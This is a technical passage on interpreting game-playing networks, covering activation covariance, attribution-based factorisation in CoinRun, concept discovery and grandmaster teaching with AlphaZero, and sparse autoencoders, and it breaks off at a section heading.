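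For choosing moves, each position in block 20 corresponds to the square where a move starts. A factor for a strong knight jump from g3 to f5 would therefore shade g3. A reader who expects the shading to show something about g3 itself, such as whether it is attacked, could easily conclude that the factor makes no sense. The value head does not require this correspondence, because it includes a layer with separate weights for every square, so information about the expected result could be stored at any position.

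The third suggestion, that late factors are too complex to read on their own, fits the overall pattern best. If it is right, readability should decline with depth, which is roughly what the team found. It is also the hardest to refute, because one can call any unexplained factor too complex. Testing it would require predicting a late factor's weights from earlier factors that already have names. A successful prediction would show that the late factor is a complicated combination of understandable parts. If the prediction failed, all three suggestions would remain possible, and the factor might also come from just one of several equally good ways to split up the layer.

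### Activation-input covariance

McGrath and colleagues also used a simpler companion method, activation-input covariance, which relates an activation directly to the pieces on the board. Take one activation a, meaning one channel on one square, and one entry x of the input, such as whether there is a white pawn on e5. Their covariance over a set of positions is

cov(a, x) = average of (a − mean of a)(x − mean of x)

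When x is either 0 or 1, this simplifies to

cov(a, x) = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

where q is the share of positions with the pawn on e5, m₁ is the average activation in those positions and m₀ is the average in the rest. If the pawn is there 20% of the time and the activation averages 3 with it and 1 without it, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32. Repeating this for every kind of piece on every square gives a set of boards that show which pieces tend to go with a high activation and which with a low one.

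Covariance analysis needs no concept labels or choice of K, and it gives a unique result for any given set of positions. It works well for finding relationships such as the e4 channel's response to opposing central pawns. NMF shows where on the board a mixture of channels is active, while covariance shows which pieces accompany that activity, so a tentative interpretation from one can be checked against the other.

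Covariance is limited in the late layers because it considers only one piece on one square at a time. Suppose an activation is 1 when exactly one of two pieces is present and 0 otherwise, and each piece is present half the time, independently of the other. The activation then averages ½ whether or not either given piece is present, so both covariances are zero even though the two pieces together completely determine the activation. Many chess concepts depend on combinations in this way, such as a rook on an open file, which matters because the file has no pawns.

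The size of the covariance also depends on how often a piece is on a square. If the pawn in the example above were there in only 1% of positions, the covariance would drop from 0.32 to about 0.02, even though the pawn would make the same difference to the activation. Covariance also arises when pieces tend to appear together. A white king on g1 often has a rook beside it on f1, so an activation that depends only on the king will covary with the rook too.

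### Factorising what matters to the output

NMF prioritises fitting large activations, which need not be the ones the network uses. If someone multiplied one channel by 10 in every block and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, AlphaZero would play exactly the same moves. But errors on that channel would count 100 times as much in the fit, so NMF could return quite different factors.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, dealt with this by factorising attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributes to an output. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs right, avoids buzzsaws and enemies, and collects a coin at the end. The network receives a single 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory, so the game draws the player's speed in the top left corner of the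 image. Like AlphaZero, the network outputs probabilities for its actions and a value. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value estimates the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

To compute attributions, the team used a method called integrated gradients. Let F(a) be the value that the rest of the network computes from a layer's activation a. The attribution of one entry aᵢ is

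attributionᵢ = aᵢ × (average slope of F with respect to aᵢ as the activation grows from 0 to a)

These attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the whole change in value among the entries. Averaging the slope matters when an effect levels off. Suppose the value rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the slope is 0, so multiplying the activation by this slope would give an attribution of 0. The average slope over the path from 0 to 2 is ½, which gives the correct total of 2 × ½ = 1. Multiplying a channel's activations by 10 doesn't change its attributions, because the slope shrinks to a tenth.

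Attributions can be negative, for example when a buzzsaw ahead lowers the chance of success. Hilton and colleagues therefore separated the positive and negative parts before running NMF. A row such as (3, −2) becomes two rows, (3, 0) and (0, 2).

They compared the two kinds of factorisation on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. When they ran NMF on the activations with 16 factors, the first four corresponded to a short wall, the speed display or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. When they used attributions and only four factors, they got buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or an enemy moving right. The attribution factors are clearly closer to what determines whether the player survives. However, the comparison somewhat favours attributions, because it includes all four attribution factors but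 only the first four of the 16 activation factors, and the other twelve also included coins and buzzsaws.

In both cases, most factors consisted almost entirely of a single channel. NMF was mostly selecting channels that already represented a concept, and had little mixing to undo. This makes CoinRun an easier case than a network in superposition would be.

Even so, not every factor corresponded to a single feature. The coin factor also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when the player was moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the network could use the same channel for both without confusing them. Hilton and colleagues noticed this by finding the strongest example separately for each location in the image. Doing the same for each square of the chessboard would show whether some of AlphaZero's late factors mean different things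 in different places, which a single label for the whole board would miss.

One problem with attributions was that a buzzsaw sometimes received positive attribution in one place and negative attribution right next to it. The team's best guess is that correlated features cause this. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but the wall receives negative attribution in the second case.

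Unusual images were also hard to explain. In one, the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw, and its value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one time step. Most factors then received both positive and negative attribution, and the factors left out a significant part of the total. NMF gives every image equal weight, so rare ones have little influence on which factors it finds. The same would apply to chess, where the positions that decide a game may be a small fraction of the 10,000.

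### Removing a factor from the network

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their factors by editing the network. For a factor with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that that layer ignored the activation's component along v, and then ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right | Other failures |
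|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The first edit is good evidence that the factor's label is correct. Deaths by buzzsaw rose more than thirtyfold, while other failures hardly changed. The evidence from the second edit is a little less clear, because deaths from enemies moving right rose about eightfold as well. The team points out that enemies can turn round, so the network may have failed to detect some of them while they were still moving left.

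However, the network must have ways of detecting buzzsaws, besides the buzzsaw factor, that the interface hadn't revealed. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed on 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the 12.76% for the edited network. Repeated editing made the network at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before it damaged other abilities.

McGrath and colleagues have no comparable result for the 720 chess factors. They computed their factors from activations alone, so some of the late ones may have little effect on either head, and the effort spent naming those may be misplaced. Factorising attributions to v, or to the probability of a particular move, would at least direct that effort towards factors that affect the output.

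### When do readable features appear?

Hilton and colleagues could easily find readable features only in that one convolutional layer. Earlier layers seemed to detect memorised arrangements of colours. Later layers responded to mixtures of objects and were hard to interpret, as in AlphaZero, even though this network had only five convolutional layers.

The readable layer represents objects, and the game randomises how objects are arranged. This observation led to the diversity hypothesis: features that people can interpret tend to form at a given level of abstraction when, and only when, the training data vary enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network trained on a few game levels can memorise them, while one that faces endless new levels has to learn features that generalise, and general features are easier to recognise.

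To test this, they chose seven numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each network were. The ratings below are averages over both networks and both researchers, with the range in brackets.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
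| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the difference. The trend is strong and holds despite considerable disagreement between the raters. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%.

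The ratings need some caution because the researchers, though not told how many levels a network had trained on, could partly guess from how smoothly its value changed over time. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Training on more levels also improved performance on new levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation. Generalisation and the readability of features didn't rise quite together, since networks trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new ones while only about a third of their features were readable.

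The team also tried to visualize what each channel responds to by adjusting an image until the channel became as active as possible, but this produced only shapeless clouds of colour. If the problem was a lack of visual variety, retraining the network with randomly generated graphics should have helped, but it made no noticeable difference. This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The team suggests that the relevant diversity may be relative to what the task requires, since an agent can still play CoinRun using simple visual shortcuts. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone has to decide what the task requires.

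The network's design probably also made it more readable. Hilton and colleagues used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 and removed the residual connections to try to make the network easier to interpret. Having fewer layers seemed to matter most, because it concentrated the object features in one place instead of spreading them over several layers. By comparison, AlphaZero has 20 residual blocks.

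It is unclear what the hypothesis implies for chess. Self-play produces an enormous variety of positions, so one might expect readable features at every level, from single attacks to long-term plans. If so, the unexplained late factors count against the hypothesis. But the late layers may contain general features that NMF splits incorrectly or that chess players have no words for. Nobody seems to have published a direct retest since 2020. To run one in chess, researchers could train several AlphaZero-style networks from increasingly varied sets of starting positions, then ask chess players to rate the late factors without knowing which network they came from.

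## Finding concepts by comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

Non-negative matrix factorisation treats every square of every position as a separate example, so it can't find an idea that unfolds over several moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero by comparing lines of play that its search chose with lines it rejected. They then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn from the results. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in March 2025.

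The team calls this kind of idea a dynamic concept, meaning one that motivates a sequence of moves, whereas a static concept is present in a single position. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, a plan that only becomes visible over several moves.

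The method needs no concept labels, but it still relies on the search to determine which line is better. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates the method to representation engineering, which uses directions in activations to monitor and control AI systems. It also mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that unsupervised methods should also work on superhuman systems. Chess is a reasonable test case because AlphaZero plays better than anyone who could label its concepts.

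### Choosing the positions and the lines

Most positions in AlphaZero's games would probably yield familiar concepts. The team therefore took two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points and kept the positions where their policy heads prefer different moves. A 75-point gap is small; the stronger version should score about 61%, counting draws as half. When versions this close in strength disagree, the reason may be something the network learned late in training, though some disagreements could be near-ties between two good moves.

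For each position, AlphaZero runs its tree search. The chosen rollout follows the move with the highest estimated value at every step, for both players. The team contrasts it with rollouts from the same tree that have a lower estimated value or fewer visits. The team discards pairs with similar values and visit counts, because the search may have chosen between the two rollouts arbitrarily.

The network then processes each position along both lines, and the team records its activations at one layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the weaker one. The method looks for a vector v that satisfies

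v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where v · z means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Among the vectors that satisfy this, it chooses the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + …, the same sum that the L1 penalty keeps small in a concept probe. The constraints are linear, which makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the smallest possible sum without getting stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours.

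Many vectors fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore add weaker lines that branch off after one move of the chosen line, after two moves, and so on. They stop five moves before the end of the chosen line so that each comparison is long enough. The extra constraints should reduce noise in v and make it less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

A plan can also aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The concept should then be weaker in the chosen line, so the team reverses the inequality, which only changes the sign of v. A vector for "more active pieces" and one for "fewer passive pieces" could be exact opposites, so someone has to look at the positions to decide which description fits.

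### The zero vector, and an example

The problem as printed has a useless solution. If every entry of v is zero, both sides of each constraint are zero, so all the constraints hold, and no vector has a smaller sum. The preprint's appendix repeats the constraints in the same form and names only the software, a Python package called cvxpy. The team evidently obtained vectors other than zero, so its code must have excluded zero somehow. A standard way is to require a margin,

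v · (z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1

Suppose a layer has three numbers and each line lasts two steps. The differences z⁺ − z⁻ are (2, 1, 0) at the first step and (1, 3, −1) at the second. Here are four candidate vectors.

| Vector | Score difference, step 1 | Score difference, step 2 | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

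Without a margin, the solution would be the zero vector. A margin of 1 rules it out, because the zero vector then fails both constraints, and (0.4, 0.2, 0) has the smallest sum of the vectors that satisfy them. The third entry stays at zero because a weight there would add more to the sum than it would let the other entries shrink. The choice of 1 is harmless, since a margin of 2 would just double the vector.

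The example also shows that "sparse" is approximate here. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have one non-zero entry, but the method selects a vector with two. It minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values as a convenient substitute for the number of non-zero entries, which would be much harder to minimise.

### Why finding a vector proves little

The layers the team studied have 16,384 numbers each, so even a hundred comparisons leave far more unknowns than constraints. As long as the differences are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), some vector will satisfy all of them, even if the chosen lines have no idea in common. The team acknowledges that many of its vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

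The next step is to look for prototypes, new positions in which the constraints for v also hold when AlphaZero runs its search. This is a better test, but in a large enough collection of games, almost any vector would have prototypes. If each comparison in a ten-step line were an independent coin toss, a random vector would satisfy all ten in about one position in a thousand. The real rate is probably higher, because neighbouring positions in a line have similar activations.

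The vector v might also capture only how good a position is. The search selects the chosen line because its estimated result is better, so any direction that roughly tracks the value could satisfy many of the constraints, especially when they cover only one player's turns, as the method allows. Such a vector would group positions that have strong moves but no common plan. Removing the direction that best predicts the value before fitting v would help rule this out.

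### Can another network learn the concept?

The team's main filter is teachability. If v represents a useful concept, a weaker network that studies some of v's prototypes should get better at the ones it has not seen.

The teacher is AlphaZero, and the student is an earlier checkpoint of the same network, saved during training. A network with no training would know too little chess to learn from a small set of examples. To check that the student doesn't already know the concept, the team measures

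overlap = share of test positions where student and teacher prefer the same move

and uses the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. A student that agrees with AlphaZero on 9 of 50 positions, for example, has an overlap of 0.18 and qualifies. The team splits the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

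over the training positions x. Here π_teacher and π_student are the two networks' move probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ. After training, the team measures the overlap again on the test set.

Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so as a baseline the team trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's play. In the plotted examples, the student started from a checkpoint at 16,000 training steps. Students that studied prototypes did better on unseen prototypes than students that studied random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

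Training on the prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. This suggests that the prototypes are efficient teaching material, but it weakens the case that each vector isolates a particular concept. A student that had learned only to regroup its pieces across the board should improve mainly in positions where regrouping is the right plan. We would expect general improvement if the prototypes simply contained more instructive moves.

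A control using prototypes selected by a random vector in the same way would separate these explanations. The journal version states that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but it plots a comparison with random positions instead. Another useful test would be to train the student on one discovered concept and examine it on another. If each concept is distinct, the student should do best on the one it was trained on.

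This filter is best known for removing 97.6% of the concepts, but both versions attribute that figure to choosing as the student the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. It isn't obvious how choosing a student could remove a concept. Perhaps the team dropped concepts for which no suitable checkpoint existed, or the figure covers the whole teachability stage. If the first explanation is right, it would be a mistake to quote 97.6% as the share of concepts that students failed to learn.

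### Does AlphaZero's play contain more concepts than human play?

A concept can be teachable even if every grandmaster already knows it. To find where new concepts might be, the team passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and positions from grandmasters' games, through the network and compared the ranks of the two sets of activations.

The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions they span. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

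| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The team seems to count layers from zero, so layer 19 would be the output of the twentieth and last residual block. Layer 23 is in the policy head. The rank is higher for AlphaZero's games in both layers, by 412 at layer 19 and 227 at layer 23, so the team looked for new concepts in these two layers.

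Schut and colleagues describe rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. It is a poor proxy because it can be either lower or higher than that number. Three features in superposition can share two dimensions, so activations of rank 2 may represent three concepts. Conversely, a network might record a quantity and its square, as (1, 1) when the quantity is 1 and (2, 4) when it is 2. Those activations have rank 2, though only one quantity varies.

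The difference of 412 means that at least 412 independent directions lie in the span of AlphaZero's games but outside the span of the human games. The human games may also span directions that AlphaZero's games do not. A direction missing from the human games does not have to represent a good idea, since it could come from unusual arrangements of pieces that people rarely reach.

The team anticipates part of this objection. AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones, so their positions could be more varied for reasons unrelated to concepts. Since the rank of the raw input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), the team concludes that greater variety doesn't explain the difference.

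Even when the inputs from two collections of positions have the same rank, the network's activations can have an extra direction in one of them without any player having had a new idea, because the rank of the input ignores combinations. Suppose two input numbers record whether a rook is on a1 and whether a knight is on f5. One collection has positions with only the rook, (1, 0), and positions with only the knight, (0, 1). A second collection has these and also positions with both, (1, 1). The inputs from each collection have rank 2. But if the network has a channel that is active only when both pieces are present, its activations gain a new direction in the second collection.

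One could easily measure how much the ranks vary by chance by splitting AlphaZero's games in half and comparing the two halves. Repeating the calculation with fewer positions would show whether the ranks have levelled off. The team used more positions than the layers have dimensions, so the sample size doesn't limit the rank to less than 16,384, but the rank could still change with more positions.

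### The novelty score

Having chosen the layers, the team scores individual vectors for novelty. Singular value decomposition summarises each collection of activations by a set of directions at right angles to one another, starting with those along which the activations are largest. Let h₁, h₂, … be the directions for human games and a₁, a₂, … those for AlphaZero's games. With k directions of each, and measuring errors as squared distances, the novelty of v is

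min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

This is the error in rebuilding v from the human directions minus the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. Because each set consists of perpendicular directions of length 1, the expression simplifies to

Σ (v · aᵢ)² − Σ (v · hᵢ)²

The earlier vector (0.4, 0.2, 0) has a novelty of 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12 when k = 1, a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and h₁ = (0, 1, 0). AlphaZero's games therefore account for this vector better than human games do.

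The printed formula takes its directions from the wrong matrix. If Z has one row per position and Z = UΣVᵀ, the columns of U have one entry per position, but v has one entry per dimension of the layer, so the directions must come from V. The error is presumably only in the notation.

A vector passes the filter if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it better at every value of k the team tried. Setting k to the full rank would have favoured AlphaZero's games, which have more directions. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that passed the first one. If both published percentages describe successive filters, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors remained.

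Nearly three quarters of the vectors passed. Because the method derives them from AlphaZero's games, they would be expected to fit those games better even when the ideas are familiar. A fair comparison would derive vectors from human games in the same way and count how many pass. Without that comparison, the score can rank vectors by their relation to the two collections, but a positive score is weak evidence that a concept is new to people.

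The team cautions that any new chess concept will be close to general ideas players already have, such as sacrificing material for a lasting advantage, and that any description of it will use existing words. A familiar idea may still be new when applied in unfamiliar circumstances. The mathematical score doesn't depend on verbal descriptions, but it measures novelty against the games people have played rather than what they know.

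### Steering on strategic puzzles

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses a concept vector when it chooses a move. As with a concept probe, a vector can separate chosen lines from rejected ones because it correlates with something else that the policy head uses.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues gave the network puzzles with strategic themes and steered it along concept vectors to see how its answers changed. If a theme's vector captures something the policy head uses, a push along it should help the network find the right move more often than an equally large push in a random direction.

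The preprint gives the results only in a figure, without stating the size of any effect. Strategic themes are also among the study's human-labelled concepts, so the test shows more about whether the optimisation method can find useful vectors than about whether the unlabelled vectors that passed the two filters affect AlphaZero's play. Repeating the test on each surviving vector's own prototypes would examine that second question directly, and would also identify teachable vectors that the network does not use.

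### Teaching four grandmasters

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Each puzzle is a prototype, and its solution is the move AlphaZero selects.

In phase 1, the players solved puzzles to establish a baseline. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines from the search. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The players never saw a label or description of any concept, and they did not know which puzzles shared a concept.

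The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The last entry, 7 of 15, is probably a misprint for 7 of 16. Seven of 15 is 47%, while the preprint's 44% and the journal's stated gain of 6 percentage points both fit 7 of 16. If so, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 additional solutions, and the fourth for 1.

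All four improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely for each of the 10 concepts whose scores changed, 8 or more scores would have risen about 5.5% of the time.

The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose in 8 cases, stayed the same in 3 and fell in 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Because scores are whole numbers, the standard error can't be below about 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence that the players did better in phase 3, but it is much weaker than the published standard error would suggest.

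Because the two phases used different puzzles, a player could also improve by getting easier ones the second time. Puzzles were allocated randomly, so differences in difficulty are equally likely to raise or lower the measured gain and should not bias the result, but with four puzzles per concept they add a lot of noise. The first grandmaster may have been unlucky with the 12 puzzles he or she failed to solve, in which case some of the later gain would have appeared without any lesson. Giving one player's phase 1 puzzles to another player in phase 3 would partly address this, but it requires players to share concepts. Here every grandmaster had a different set of concepts, because the team wanted to cover as many as possible.

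The lack of a control group is more serious. The team recognises that the lesson may have primed players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. It argues that players at this level already look for such moves routinely, so they are harder to prime. That is plausible, but the players knew the study was about AlphaZero, and seeing a dozen of its solutions could easily have made them more willing to consider a strange-looking move.

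The experiment with student networks included a control lesson made of random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the experiment with grandmasters did not. A second group of players could have studied such positions and then taken the same phase 3 test. Alternatively, each player could have been given some puzzles for concepts the lesson didn't cover. If scores on those puzzles had risen equally, priming or practice would explain the gain. The first design would need more elite players, while the second would need only more time from the same players, though their time was scarce.

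### What counts as a correct answer

A grandmaster's answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible default because AlphaZero is stronger than any person, but chess positions often have several good moves, and a player who found an equally good alternative would have received no credit. The method establishes only that the chosen line beats a particular weaker line, not that every other move is worse.

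The players may therefore have improved because they learned to find better moves, or because they learned to predict AlphaZero's preferences among moves of similar quality. Scoring each answer by how much it lowers a strong engine's evaluation could distinguish these explanations. Players who had only learned AlphaZero's style would match its moves more often, but their answers would not lower the evaluation any less than before.

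In some puzzles, the difference clearly matters. In one, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points of material for 6 on the usual scale. This sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White stands better, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

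In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move to d2 prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first and improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept. The player called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural". Grandmasters also called other ideas in the study clever or very interesting, and said some were hard to spot.

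These comments are evidence that the lines contain ideas strong players find unusual, but they give little evidence that the puzzles share one concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses by tactical means to reach strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many good moves.

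The team sought a better description by connecting the discovered vectors with human-labelled ones in a graph, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. This concept has positive links to space (control of territory) for White and to recapturing. Both fit the puzzles, but many ordinary plans also gain space and recapture pieces, so the graph shows which familiar concepts this one is close to but not how it differs from them.

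### Limits and follow-up

The team notes that the search considers only sparse linear vectors and assumes that one concept explains a plan. It would therefore miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it both gains space and restrains a knight, the method has to fit one vector to both reasons and may blend them. Contrastive sparse autoencoders relax the one-concept assumption by learning many features at once from pairs of lines.

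The vector v only has to separate some lines from others, whereas NMF has to approximate the layer's activations as a whole. Even a complete list of the surviving vectors would therefore not show what fraction of layer 19 they cover, or whether they correspond to any of the late factors that McGrath and colleagues could not name.

The team calls the human experiment a proof of concept and recommends a larger one. It suggests giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejects those moves. The journal version reports results from the same four grandmasters as the preprint. Lisa Schut's Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), followed the same year, but there seems to be no larger study with a control group so far.

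Outsiders can't repeat the discovery step on this network because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The team withheld the players' individual answers for privacy but published all the puzzles from the human experiment. Other researchers could therefore teach those puzzles to one group of strong players, give a second group random positions from a comparable engine such as Leela Chess Zero (an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero), and compare the two groups on the same final test.

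## Sparse autoencoders on game-playing and robot networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of hundreds or thousands of features at once, but rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. By comparison, McGrath and colleagues' matrix factorisation produced 36 factors for a layer of 256 channels, and Schut and colleagues' method fits one vector at a time. Two groups introduced SAEs for language models in 2023, and other researchers have since tried them on networks that play games or control robots.

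Many of these networks were trained without reinforcement learning. Some learned to predict moves in game records, and most of the robot networks learned to imitate demonstrations. Their late layers therefore help compute different outputs from AlphaZero's.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the network they want to study, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses that list to compute an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

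f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e has one row per feature and W_d has one column per feature. The column is the feature's direction in activation space. The constant b_d is a baseline activation that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. A negative entry in b_e keeps a feature at zero unless the activation points strongly enough in the right direction. Training chooses the weights and constants that minimise the average of

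‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second part is an L1 penalty on the SAE's feature strengths, so each position can use a different small set of features. A concept probe has a similar penalty, but on its weights, so it relies on the same few numbers for every position.

Halving every strength and doubling the length of every column of W_d lowers this loss, because it halves the penalty and leaves x̂ the same. To prevent this, one can fix the length of each column at 1 or multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

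### Three features in two channels

Suppose a network stores three features in a layer with two channels by pointing them 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. The network also adds 1 to both channels so that no activation is negative.

| Active feature | Activation | Weights on the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) | SAE feature strengths |
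|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (0.5, 1.87) | 0.5 and 1.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | (0.5, 0.13) | 0.5 and 0.13 | 0, 0, 1 |

Non-negative matrix factorisation with two factors can rebuild all three activations exactly (third column), but both factors are present in all three, so neither identifies a feature. Other choices of factors help only partly. With the factors (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, 0.13), the second and third features each get their own factor, but the first is a mixture of 0.27 of one and 3.73 of the other.

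An SAE with three features can separate them. Its b_d is (1, 1), its b_e is zero, and the three directions are the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d. When the first feature is active, the encoder subtracts (1, 1) from (2, 1) to get (1, 0). It then measures (1, 0) along the three directions and applies the ReLU, which leaves only the first feature, with strength 1, as in the earlier example of superposition. The decoder returns (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

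A larger dictionary would not be enough without the penalty, because several solutions can have the same squared error. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 would rebuild the first activation just as well, but with a penalty of 4λ instead of λ. A dictionary made of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could also rebuild every activation, but it would need two active features for the second and third, so its average penalty would be about 1.24λ.

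The same penalty can produce the wrong dictionary when features occur together. If the first two features were always active together, their sum would be (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. A single dictionary entry in that direction would represent the pair with a penalty of λ, while two separate entries would incur a penalty of 2λ. Chess positions have many such pairs, like a castled king and the rook beside it, so an SAE may merge concepts that the network represents separately.

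### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature has true strength a and the SAE gives it activation f, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the activation is 2.5.

There are several ways to reduce it. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) raises each feature's strength in the penalty to the power p, lowering p from 1 to 0.2 during training. Two features of strength 0.5 incur the same total penalty as one of strength 1 when p = 1, but about 1.74 times as much when p = 0.2, so the penalty becomes closer to counting active features. A gated SAE uses separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strong it is, which takes about 50% more computation.

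TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so there is no pressure to shrink the ones it keeps. However, a nearly empty endgame gets as many features as a crowded middlegame. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to another.

JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, an input of 0.8 becomes 0 and an input of 3 stays at 3. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would also turn 0.8 into 0, but it would reduce 3 to 2. JumpReLU therefore lets the number of active features vary without reducing their values. The threshold is hard to train because the output jumps there and ordinary gradients don't show which way to move it, so training relies on an approximation. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) credits JumpReLU with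 better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

### The board-game benchmark of 2024

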